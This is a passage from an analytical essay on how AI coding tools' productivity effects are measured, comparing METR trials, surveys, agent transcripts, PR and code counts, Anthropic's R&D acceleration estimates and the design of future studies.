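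Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national output grows only modestly. This is plausible, but people also misjudge how much time AI saves on work they would have done anyway, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Comparing workers' reports with national output doesn't reveal how much each effect contributes to the gap.

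### How the ordering can fail

The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. Suppose the engineer with the eight-hour day wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and spends six hours on them and two on PRs. The engineer finishes 6 documents and 4 PRs, which would take 10 hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is then 1.25, below the 1.33 for old tasks, and uplift in value is only 1.22.

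METR lists other reasons the ordering could reverse. Developers may use an agent on unsuitable work to learn how it behaves, which takes time now but may help them later. Employers also find it hard to reward people for the value they produce, so people may choose tasks with some other goal in mind. There is also no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks.

The version of the inequality that compares values directly also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Suppose an engineer only fixes bugs, AI doubles the speed, and the second batch of bugs matters half as much as the first. Uplift on both old and new tasks is 2, but value rises by a factor of only 1.5. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore offer another definition, which divides the time needed to produce a given value without AI by the time needed with AI. This works even when we can only rank outcomes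 by value. But the result may depend on whether we use the value of the old work or the new work.

### Where the usual metrics fit

| Metric | Closest measure of uplift | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a task list written without AI in mind | Old tasks | The list may not represent the whole job |
| Time on tasks chosen by people who have AI | New tasks | People may withhold some tasks |
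| Time saved in records of AI use | New tasks | Leaves out work done without AI |
| Survey question about speed | Usually new tasks | Relies on guesses about work without AI |
| Survey question about value | Value | Relies on guesses, and value is hard to judge |
| Count of PRs, commits or lines | None | Gives every item equal weight and omits other work |

METR's first trial comes closest to measuring old tasks, those developers would have done without AI, since developers in early 2025 didn't seem to be changing what they worked on because of it. But METR acknowledges that the tasks in its trials may fall somewhere between old and new. The change from a slowdown in the first trial to an apparent speedup in the second is therefore harder to interpret, because the tasks may have changed along with the tools.

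Output counts don't exactly match any of the three measures. In the first example, the number of PRs doubles while the highest uplift is only 1.5, because the count excludes documents. If AI had sped up only document writing, the engineer would still have written four PRs, and a PR count would have shown no gain.

Counting documents as well would help, but the count would still need weights. If hours stay the same, weighting each item by the time it takes without AI gives exactly the uplift on new tasks (12 ÷ 8 in the example), and weighting by the time it takes with AI gives exactly the uplift on old tasks (8 ÷ 6). A plain PR count gives a one-line correction the same weight as a week's work, so its growth can be higher or lower than all three uplifts. The 26% increase in PRs in the three company trials could therefore accompany a larger or smaller gain in value.

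Some estimates mix the two lists. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that using Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took 11% as the share of work, by wages, in tasks where people regularly use Claude, and estimated that using it saves 80% of the time on those tasks. They then calculated 0.11 × ln 5 using Hulten's theorem, which assumes that people spend the same share of their time on a task after it becomes faster to do.

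METR thinks the result is probably too high, though it might seem to be a lower bound because the weights come from old tasks. METR's reason is that the 80% time saving comes from the jobs people chose to give Claude. Claude may translate a particular paragraph in a fifth of the time, but that doesn't mean everything a translator did before AI would go five times as fast.

### What workers report about speed and value

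Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

One of the value questions asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace the respondent. The remaining question asked for a fraction of value, and METR designed it so the answer should be about 1 divided by the answer in months. The answers didn't match, so at least some respondents were unsure what they were estimating.

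People gave higher answers for speed than for value, as the theory predicts, although METR had expected a larger gap. People who find value hard to judge may base their answers on speed instead, which would narrow the gap.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI before. METR also looked more closely at seven respondents who had answered 10 or more on at least two value questions. It found public work from only two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

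Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at that time, when their tasks were actually taking longer with AI. Agreement between surveys is therefore poor evidence that either is accurate.

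As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which suggests that respondents value the tools. But the answers varied enormously, Claude had estimated the salaries, and most of the benefit of faster work goes to employers. METR considers this weak evidence.

### Time saved in agent transcripts

A researcher at METR tried to estimate time savings from records of work instead of memories, using 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce the parts that succeeded. The researcher divided this by the time each person had spent, measured as the total of the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted only once,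 however many agents were running.

The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. They cover only work done with Claude Code, so the gain over a whole workday, including meetings, would be smaller.

Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, were also common. One person looked back at eight PRs and judged that about three and a half of them were this kind of work. These made up 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If they were worth nothing, a 10x time saving would fall to 5.3x.

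The AI model's estimates typically differed from 34 estimates made by people by a factor of up to two or three. Most of the model's estimates were too long, which makes the savings look larger. When staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the model's central estimate.

The person with the largest saving ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged about 1 to 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but it may also lead people to add less valuable work to keep the agents busy. The comparison covers only seven people, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

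Researchers can instead give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the refusals that damaged METR's second trial, but it also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Because the task is fixed, the design also excludes any gain from choosing different work.

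### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the best-known count of output from an AI company. The company's engineers shipped, on average, eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2025. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what this increase would mean for the value of a researcher's work. Kwa gives the baseline as 2021 to 2024 and presents the estimate as a personal view that some colleagues disagree with.

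The simplest version of the model combines code with everything else a researcher does:

value = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of Mᵝ. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

This is the same kind of value function as in the example of documents and PRs, so the inequality applies. If coding took half of researchers' time and became eight times as fast, uplift would be 1.78 on old tasks and 4.5 on new ones, and the uplift in value would be between them, at 2.83.

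Kwa also varied how easily extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. The hours this frees for other work bring uplift to 2.75. If it replaces other work well, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a speedup of about 5 times is enough, and uplift is 2.91. Uplift differs little between the two cases because M is close to e² (about 7.4), where the two effects nearly cancel.

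The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took. Kwa chose 0.5 as roughly the middle of what people considered reasonable, but is very unsure of it. Uplift is 3.5 if coding took 60% of the time, 2 if it took a third, and only 1.26 if it took 11%, the share that Microsoft developers reported for coding in the narrow sense. Kwa's conclusion that uplift is probably above 2 therefore depends on the assumption that coding took well over a third of researchers' time.

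Kwa gives three plausible reasons the estimate could be too high, one of which is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95% interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by a central value of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2.1, or possibly slightly less if AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the baseline in three consecutive quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

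Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a web page for watching long agent runs. Redwood Research made a similar argument in a post, guessing that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. One reader objected that developers at good organisations are responsible for the quality of what they commit. That is a fair defence of the code's quality, but a well-written tool can still be unnecessary. A reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

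Finally, researchers may write code because working with agents is fun or because their employer encourages it. The model estimates the value of code from the time people spend on it, so it would count this coding as a gain.

These discounts multiply. Nate Rush, a lead author of METR's first trial, suggested that if AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remained after adjusting for that had very little value, the real increase in code would be nearer 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. His objection is strong because neither discount is extreme and nobody outside Anthropic can measure them. The estimate of 2.83 could also be too low, because it assumes that AI does not speed up other work. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises to 3.2.

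Anthropic's estimate of its overall gain was far below eightfold. In April 2026, it described the acceleration as "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress, with AI helping mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. This doesn't contradict Kwa's figure, because progress also depends on computing power. A rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast.

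### What METR used to assess Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data, which included lines of code and pull requests, computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

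The main published evidence is an index that combines the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. After October 2025, the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It tracks value more closely than a code count does, because splitting PRs or building unneeded tools doesn't raise it. But it reflects everything that affects progress, so METR had to judge separately how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR put the share at about 80%, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look too large.

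Staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls, where those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

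It is harder to tell how much weight METR gave to code volume. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version of the assessment therefore supports an estimate based mainly on benchmark scores, and outsiders can't use it to check whether an eightfold increase in code accompanied a two- to threefold increase in research.

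## Separating the effect of the metric from the effect of the setting

The gap between Anthropic's code count and METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests that the choice of metric can greatly change a result. But most studies that disagree also differ in their developers, codebases, tools and methods. We can separate the effect of the metric from the effects of these other differences by comparing several metrics in one setting, then one metric across several settings.

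### Why pooling the studies doesn't help

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 productivity estimates from 14 studies. The studies used different units, so the meta-analysis converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in the outcome with and without AI, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The pooled gain was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The gain was much larger in laboratories (0.73) than in companies (0.19) or open-source projects (0.01), and setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies.

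AI therefore seems to help less with real work than with exercises, but the 36% could come from the metric as easily as from the setting. All seven laboratory estimates measured task time, while seven of the nine from companies and open source counted commits or lines of code. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether the type of metric explained the difference. The other two field estimates also measured task time, which fell 21% in Google's trial and rose 19% in METR's.

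The same percentage gain also produces a smaller Hedges' g when the metric is noisier. At Microsoft, a 27% rise from 0.86 PRs a week is about 0.23 PRs. The standard deviation was 1.49, so g is about 0.16. In a timed exercise where the standard deviation is half the average, a 27% change would give a g of 0.54.

### Several metrics in one setting

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they added more code. Kwa's interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines is for the average of the ten developers who had tasks in both conditions, so individual developers may fall outside it.

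Becker and colleagues instead calculated lines of code per hour of forecast time, which adjusts for the AI group's tasks being slightly harder by chance. This figure was 47% higher with AI, but the evidence for an increase is weak (p = 0.16), because a difference at least this large would appear about one time in six if AI had no effect.

If the 47% figure is accurate, tasks done with AI produced 1.47 times as much code and took 1.19 times as long as tasks of the same forecast length done without it. Output per hour with AI was therefore 1.24 times the rate without it when measured in lines of code, but 0.84 times when measured in tasks. A study that counted only lines could have reported a gain from the same work.

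Some of the extra lines may have been useful. One developer said they probably wouldn't have put so much effort into their Python tooling without AI. But AI can also write longer code for the same function, and automated systems can generate whole files. The number of tasks is the better measure of output here because developers defined the tasks before knowing whether they could use AI.

In open-source projects that adopted Copilot, the metrics diverge in a different way. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied 7,637 GitHub projects from 2021 and 2022, using confidential data from GitHub on the share of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month. They compared projects that had Copilot users with a weighted combination of projects that had none, chosen to match the earlier trends of the projects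 with Copilot users.

Merged PRs per project rose by 5.9%, but the average time from submitting a PR to merging it rose by 8%. The number of developers contributing code rose by 3.4%, and contributions per developer rose by 2.1%. A study would therefore have found a gain of about 2% if it measured individual productivity, a gain of about 6% if it measured project output, and a delay if it measured merge times.

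The 8% increase includes time a PR spent waiting for someone to look at it, so it doesn't mean that people spent 8% more time working on each PR. Some of the increase may still be extra work, since PRs drew more discussion from more people. Overall, the number of PRs that projects merged in good time still went up. The gain for Copilot users may have been larger than these averages, because Song and colleagues counted a project as using Copilot even if only some of its contributors did.

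*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* has the widest spread between metrics. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Outcome per developer | Ratio to the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
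| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same adoption of AI therefore raised output by 30% or by 1,630%, depending on what we count. The researchers attribute the decline down the table to stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra review. In their model, if human effort stays fixed, even unlimited output from one stage can raise output at the next by a factor of at most

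(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the limit is 1.26.

Human bottlenecks probably don't explain the whole pattern. The largest drop is between lines and files, before any review, so longer code and automatically generated files are likely causes. Even before adopting agents, these developers averaged about 26,000 changed lines a week, with a standard deviation of 658,000. Few people type that much, so a small number of enormous changes must dominate the average.

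The later drops may reflect real limits on how much software people can finish. Even a release is weak evidence that anyone wants the software. The same researchers found more new apps on three of four large marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase on any of them.

### Perceived and objective results

*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares a survey with logs of developers' typing. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had increased their productivity. In the logs, the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for people who didn't use AI. The two results agree in direction, but the amount typed is a questionable measure of productivity when the tool is meant to do some of the typing.

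The review by Wittig and colleagues covers 45 papers, of which 27 explicitly studied productivity and the rest studied related outcomes such as satisfaction or stress. These papers used 187 measures, with a median of five per productivity paper. Even papers that measured the same thing often did so differently. Some timed tasks in seconds or hours, while others asked developers whether they agreed that AI saved time, so the reviewers could usually compare only the direction of the results.

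The 27 productivity papers reported 167 results. Of the 90 based on perceptions, 64 were positive (71%) and 6 negative. Of the 77 based on objective measures, 42 were positive (55%) and 11 negative.

The type of measure is associated with the result, but this doesn't show that switching from logs to a survey would make a given result more positive, because the perceived and objective results often came from different papers, with different tools, tasks and developers. If researchers tended to survey developers doing simple work and collect logs from developers doing hard work, the same gap could appear even if every developer judged their own speed perfectly.

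The reviewers' scoring rules may also have contributed. They counted a result with a statistical test as positive only if it was significant, but counted a result reported as shares of answers as positive if positive answers were clearly the most common. They could therefore score a small experiment as neutral even if it found a real 15% gain, and score a survey of the same people as positive.

A study can separate the effect of perception from the effect of setting only if it measures both perceived and actual speed on the same work. METR's first trial and the experiment by Peng and colleagues both did this, but their participants misjudged the tool's effect in opposite directions, so they don't show a consistent error that would explain the gap in the review.

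### One metric in several settings

Reported effects on PR counts range from no detectable change to gains of over 60%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite two null results from field experiments. Song and colleagues found a 5.9% gain per project, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports 65% more PRs per developer for interactive agents. The metrics differ slightly, since some studies count PRs per project and others per user, and not all require the PR to be merged.

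Task time gives a cleaner comparison. The experiment by Peng and colleagues and METR's first trial both randomly assigned AI use and timed predefined tasks. Peng and colleagues found that tasks took 56% less time with AI, while METR found that they took 19% more, and the confidence intervals are far apart. Since both studies used the same metric, the gap must come from differences in setting.

It is much harder to say which part of the setting matters. One experiment had freelancers write a small web server from scratch with autocomplete, while the other had maintainers work on large projects they knew well, mostly with Cursor. Wittig and colleagues found 44 variables that the 27 productivity papers discussed as possible influences on their results, but 21 of these appear only in METR's paper, and 12 papers discussed none.

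The best evidence on any of these factors comes from comparisons within one study, where the factor varies while the metric and method stay the same.

| Factor | Best available comparison | Does it explain why studies disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Two methods applied to the same company trials | Yes, in part |
| Tool generation | One method applied to three generations of tools | Probably, though the users also differed |
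| Developer experience | Subgroups in several studies | Unclear, because the results conflict |
| Familiarity with the code | Kinds of task in METR's trial, and roles in open-source projects | Unclear, because the results conflict |
| Age of the codebase | Newer and older repositories at one company | Plausible, but mostly conjecture |
| Length of exposure | The same developers followed over time | Conjecture, because the tools improved too |

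### Developer experience and familiarity with the code

Wittig and colleagues found that junior developers tended to gain more from AI, but that results for senior developers were inconsistent. Some papers found smaller gains for senior developers, and others found none. One paper found that only experienced developers benefited, and another found that their productivity fell.

Newer data from Microsoft don't fit a simple rule either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that mid-level engineers merged about 21% more PRs in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none. The increase was larger for junior engineers and for senior managers. It was also larger for people with short or very long tenure than for those with 5 to 15 years at the company. New employees may simply have been settling into their jobs, although the study excluded anyone with less than six months at the company.

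"Experience" can mean years of programming, seniority or time at one employer, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another. METR's first trial can't show whether experience caused the slowdown it found, because it included no inexperienced developers.

METR tested whether familiarity with the type of task mattered. Before finding out whether they could use AI, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed developers more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, and on tasks they could do without consulting documentation. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

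However, all the developers knew their repositories well, so these ratings compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks within familiar code. They can't show whether AI helps more in an unfamiliar repository.

In open-source projects, by contrast, Song and colleagues found that merged PRs rose more with Copilot among core developers, who run a project and know it best, than among peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally. The time needed to merge core developers' work also rose less.

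The two findings may be compatible, because METR measured time on fixed tasks while Song and colleagues counted contributions from volunteers. A core developer who enjoys using Copilot may spend more evenings on the project and merge more pull requests without completing any of them faster.

### The codebase, the tools and the time spent with them

The size and age of the repositories in METR's first trial could plausibly have caused its slowdown, but the trial had no comparison group of small, new projects. At the company that set out to double its PRs, the gain was larger in newer repositories, although developers may also have moved more of their work there.

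METR's later trial gives this explanation little support. Some of the newly recruited developers worked on smaller and newer projects, yet the new recruits' estimated time saving was 4%, compared with 18% for returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap, and both estimates may leave out the tasks that AI helps with most, so the result isn't good evidence against an effect of project age either.

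There is better evidence that newer tools have larger effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the gain in commits grew with each generation of tools, and changes in the effects followed major model releases. But autocomplete adopters averaged about 18 commits a week before adoption and agent adopters about 6, and AI had larger effects on less active developers. Some of the growth between generations may therefore come from differences in who adopted the tools.

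Maier and colleagues found that their pooled estimate hardly changed as they added newer studies, and suggested that better models may not be the main cause of productivity gains. This is weak evidence, because an average over many studies changes slowly and most of the field studies came later. Their search also ended in December 2025, before the command-line agents of 2026 were widely used.

Long-term studies are rare. Only 6 of the 45 papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed followed developers over a long period, and 34 observed them only once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tracks the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code, but its data can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

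### How much study design matters

Cui and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that study design affects the estimate. Their pooled observational estimate was much lower than their randomised one for the same companies and the same tool.

Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between randomised and other studies, though 16 estimates are too few to rule one out. Studies with a higher risk of bias had an average g of 0.50, against 0.08 for the rest. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it is large enough to make the pooled gain of 0.33 less convincing.

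Observational studies also need to identify who uses AI. For a 2026 *Science* paper on the global spread of AI coding, Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-assisted commits. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that studies relying on public traces can count people as non-users when their AI use leaves no trace.

Such mistakes usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose AI raises output by 30%, and 30% of the supposed non-users are secretly using it. The average output of this group is then 1.09 times what it would be without AI, so the measured gain is 1.30 ÷ 1.09, or 19%. Two studies of the same developers could therefore differ by 11 percentage points just because only one had the company's usage logs.

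### Which results conflict

Two studies conflict if they estimate the same effect for similar people, tools and work, and chance can't explain the difference between their estimates. By that standard, most of the well-known disagreements aren't conflicts.

| Results | Conflict? |
|---|---|
| METR's first trial (19% more time) and the web server experiment (56% less) | No, they cover very different work |
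| METR's first trial and the three company trials (26% more PRs) | No, the metric and the setting both differ |
| METR's first trial and its later one (18% less time for returning developers) | No, the tools and the selection of tasks changed |
| Random assignment (26%) and difference-in-differences (6%) in the company trials | Yes, though chance may explain part of the gap |
| Copilot in open source: 2% more contributions per developer and 40% more commits per adopter | Probably |
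| Lasting gains at Microsoft and fading gains from Cursor in open source | Possibly |

Differences in metric probably can't explain the whole gap between METR's first trial and the company trials. If developers in the company trials had also completed 0.84 times as much work per hour with AI while producing 1.26 times as many PRs, then by the formula for converting PR counts to a rate ratio, each PR would have to contain a third less work on average (0.84 ÷ 1.26 is 0.67), or the developers would have to spend 50% more hours on PRs in total.

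Developers could also produce more PRs by working on several tasks at once, but that is difficult with autocomplete. Changes this large seem unlikely, so differences in the developers, code and tools probably explain much of the gap. But the estimates are imprecise. If the true figures were at the nearest ends of the two intervals, 0.98 and 1.06, PRs would only need to be 8% smaller to reconcile them.

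The two Copilot estimates from open source are harder to reconcile. Both cover public GitHub projects and Copilot's autocomplete version, and their periods overlap in 2022. Song and colleagues averaged over all contributors, including those who didn't use Copilot, while *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers only adopters. But if users' merged PRs rose by 40%, as their commits did, a 2.1% average gain across all contributors would mean that users normally made only about a twentieth of the contributions. Either Copilot users were a very small part of these projects, or commits rose far more than merged PRs, or at least one estimate is wrong. GitHub's data on the share of Copilot users in each project could help distinguish between these explanations.

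The disagreement about whether gains last is also unresolved. Murphy-Hill and colleagues consider it real and suggest that the agents of 2026 may be better, or that the average gain in open source may have fallen as less enthusiastic users joined. Neither study tests these explanations. Even this comparison doesn't hold the metric fixed, because the Cursor study measured commits and lines of code while the Microsoft study measured merged PRs.

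## Choosing outcomes for a new study

Researchers can't settle most of these disagreements with existing data because the original studies didn't record the necessary outcomes. A new study can record them if its designers choose them before the work starts.

### Start from the decision

The right outcome depends on the decision the result will inform and on how large an effect would change that decision. Suppose an agent costs $450 a month for each developer, and a developer costs the company $15,000 a month. The agent pays for itself if it saves 3% of working time. If it helps only with tasks that take up half the week, it has to save 6% of the time spent on those tasks. A study that can't detect savings smaller than 20% would be of little use to this company.

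| Decision | Primary outcome | Paired outcome | Failure the pair would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a tool | Working hours per task, on tasks listed beforehand | Blind merge judgments | Developers save time by doing a poorer job |
| Staffing | Merged pull requests (PRs) per developer, counting everyone offered the tool | Reviewers' hours and later repairs | The extra PRs use up colleagues' time |
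| Forecasting AI research speed | Time to reach a fixed research result | Managers' estimates of the value of the work | The fixed task is unlike the work people now choose |

Staffing plans depend on how much whole teams finish, including members who don't use the tool, so the relevant estimate is the effect of offering the tool. Task time is a poor measure for this purpose because it leaves out reviewers' work.

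Code counts are a bad basis for forecasting research speed because coding is only part of a researcher's job (Kwa, 2026). Estimates of the labour behind AI-assisted output can also overstate the time saved. Epoch AI calls its own estimate an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

The paired outcome should be one that gets worse if people improve the primary outcome in the wrong way. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI, so their hours with and without AI were not for quite the same work. A blind review would have shown which version was better. A more expensive check is to have other developers extend the finished code, as in Borg's experiment. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes it as the first randomised trial aimed at the maintainability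 of AI-assisted code.

Throughput most needs to be paired with a second metric when staff know that it is a target, because of Goodhart's law. Reviewers' hours are the obvious choice, but companies seldom record them. According to *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025), Meta estimates the time its developers spend on each code change from tools they already use. A company could try the same for reviews, but it would first have to filter out automated reviewers. At the company that doubled its PRs, bots produced about 38% of the review records and half of the comments.

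### Tasks, developers or teams

Randomising tasks, as METR did, gives the most precise result for a given number of people. It works badly when one task affects another, for example when an agent interrupts the developer during a no-AI task.

When a study randomises developers, those given the tool can arrange their whole week around it and run several agents at once, and they have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But the groups can differ by chance. At Accenture, the developers who were about to get Copilot were already making 3.64 commits a week, against 2.56 in the control group. Cui and colleagues could adjust for this because they had months of earlier data.

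Spillovers, where one person's tool changes a colleague's output, can distort the results of both designs. Suppose two developers each merge 10 PRs a month. One gets an agent and merges 12, and the other spends so long reviewing the extra code that they merge only 9. Comparing the two gives a gain of 33%, but the pair's total has risen from 20 to 21, or 5%. Spillovers can also hide a gain if the developer with the agent fixes a colleague's bugs or lends them the tool.

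Randomising whole teams keeps most spillovers inside one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. In its Copilot trial, Microsoft randomised 1,130 developers by team and 616 individually. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares whole open-source projects, so it can pick up extra maintenance work that falls on colleagues. It compares 1,660 repositories in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with 1,095 in other languages. This comparison is not randomised, so anything else that changed for one set of languages could distort the result.

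Teams cost precision, because people on the same team have good and bad months together. The number of developers a trial needs rises by a factor of

1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

Randomizing by team instead of by individual requires 35% more people if teams have eight members and the correlation between teammates' outcomes is 0.05. The extra people are worth including in a study meant to inform a staffing decision, since that question is about teams anyway.

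### When people refuse to work without AI

The selection bias in METR's late-2025 trial will probably get worse as the tools improve. The easiest way to avoid it is to stop asking anyone to work without AI. A company deciding whether to buy a new agent doesn't need a no-AI group, because its developers would otherwise keep their current tools. However, a study without that group doesn't measure the total effect of AI, which a forecaster may still want to know.

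Staggered access, in which everyone gets the tool but in random order, is a compromise for that case and for team trials. The wait has to be long enough to learn something, and six weeks was too short at the anonymous company in Cui and colleagues' study. Microsoft's control group started asking for Copilot after about seven months. About 12 weeks seems reasonable, though it would miss gains that take longer to appear. Once the last team has access, no untreated group remains, and later comparisons depend on stronger assumptions.

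METR has listed several other ways to continue its own research:

- **Short, intensive trials.** People may accept a few days without AI when they would refuse a few months, especially for higher pay. A short trial can't show whether they get better with practice.
- **Fixed tasks.** These prevent developers from withholding tasks, but may put them to work on unfamiliar code.
- **Observational data.** Commit records and agent transcripts are cheap and cover far more work than a trial. But people mostly give an agent jobs they expect it to do well, so a high success rate in transcripts says little about the rest.
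- **Better questionnaires.** After its survey of technical workers, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. It would also like to survey the same people again, to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

Questionnaires are the weakest of these ways to measure an effect because developers have judged their own speed so badly, but they make a decent supplement. METR suggests making the answers more serious by asking people what they would accept to give up AI for a month and then, with some probability, actually taking it away.

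### How many developers a throughput trial needs

Suppose a company wants to detect a 10% rise in merged PRs. It gives half its developers a tool and compares average weekly output over T weeks. The approximate number it needs is

developers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ T] ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of weekly counts. With Microsoft's figures from before the Copilot trial, δ is 0.086 (10% of 0.86 PRs a week) and σ is 1.49. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. ρ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between developers. The value of 0.3 is a guess, and a company should replace it with a figure from its own records.

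| Length of trial | Developers per group |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 4,700 |
| 12 weeks | 1,690 |
| 26 weeks | 1,540 |
| 52 weeks | 1,480 |

Extending the trial from 26 weeks to 52 barely improves precision. The extra weeks average out noise in each developer's output, but they don't remove the differences between developers, such as between one who always merges three PRs a week and one who merges one a month.

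Adjusting for each developer's earlier output removes much of that difference. If output before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with output during it, the number of developers needed falls by 0.7², or 49%. For 26 weeks, that leaves about 785 developers per group, or 1,570 in total.

Microsoft's trial suggests that this is about right. Over the first 29 weeks, the estimated effect of being offered the tool had a standard error of 3.83% among its 1,521 developers. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) to be detected reliably, so the trial could detect a rise of about 10.7%. Detecting a 10% rise would have required about 1,750 developers.

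All these numbers are for the effect of offering the tool. If 60% of developers use the tool because of the offer, a 10% gain among those users is a 6% average gain across everyone offered it, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people, about 4,400. *Principles and Guidelines* also sets a stricter limit on false positives for novel claims, 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise any of these sample sizes by another 70%, and few companies have that many developers.

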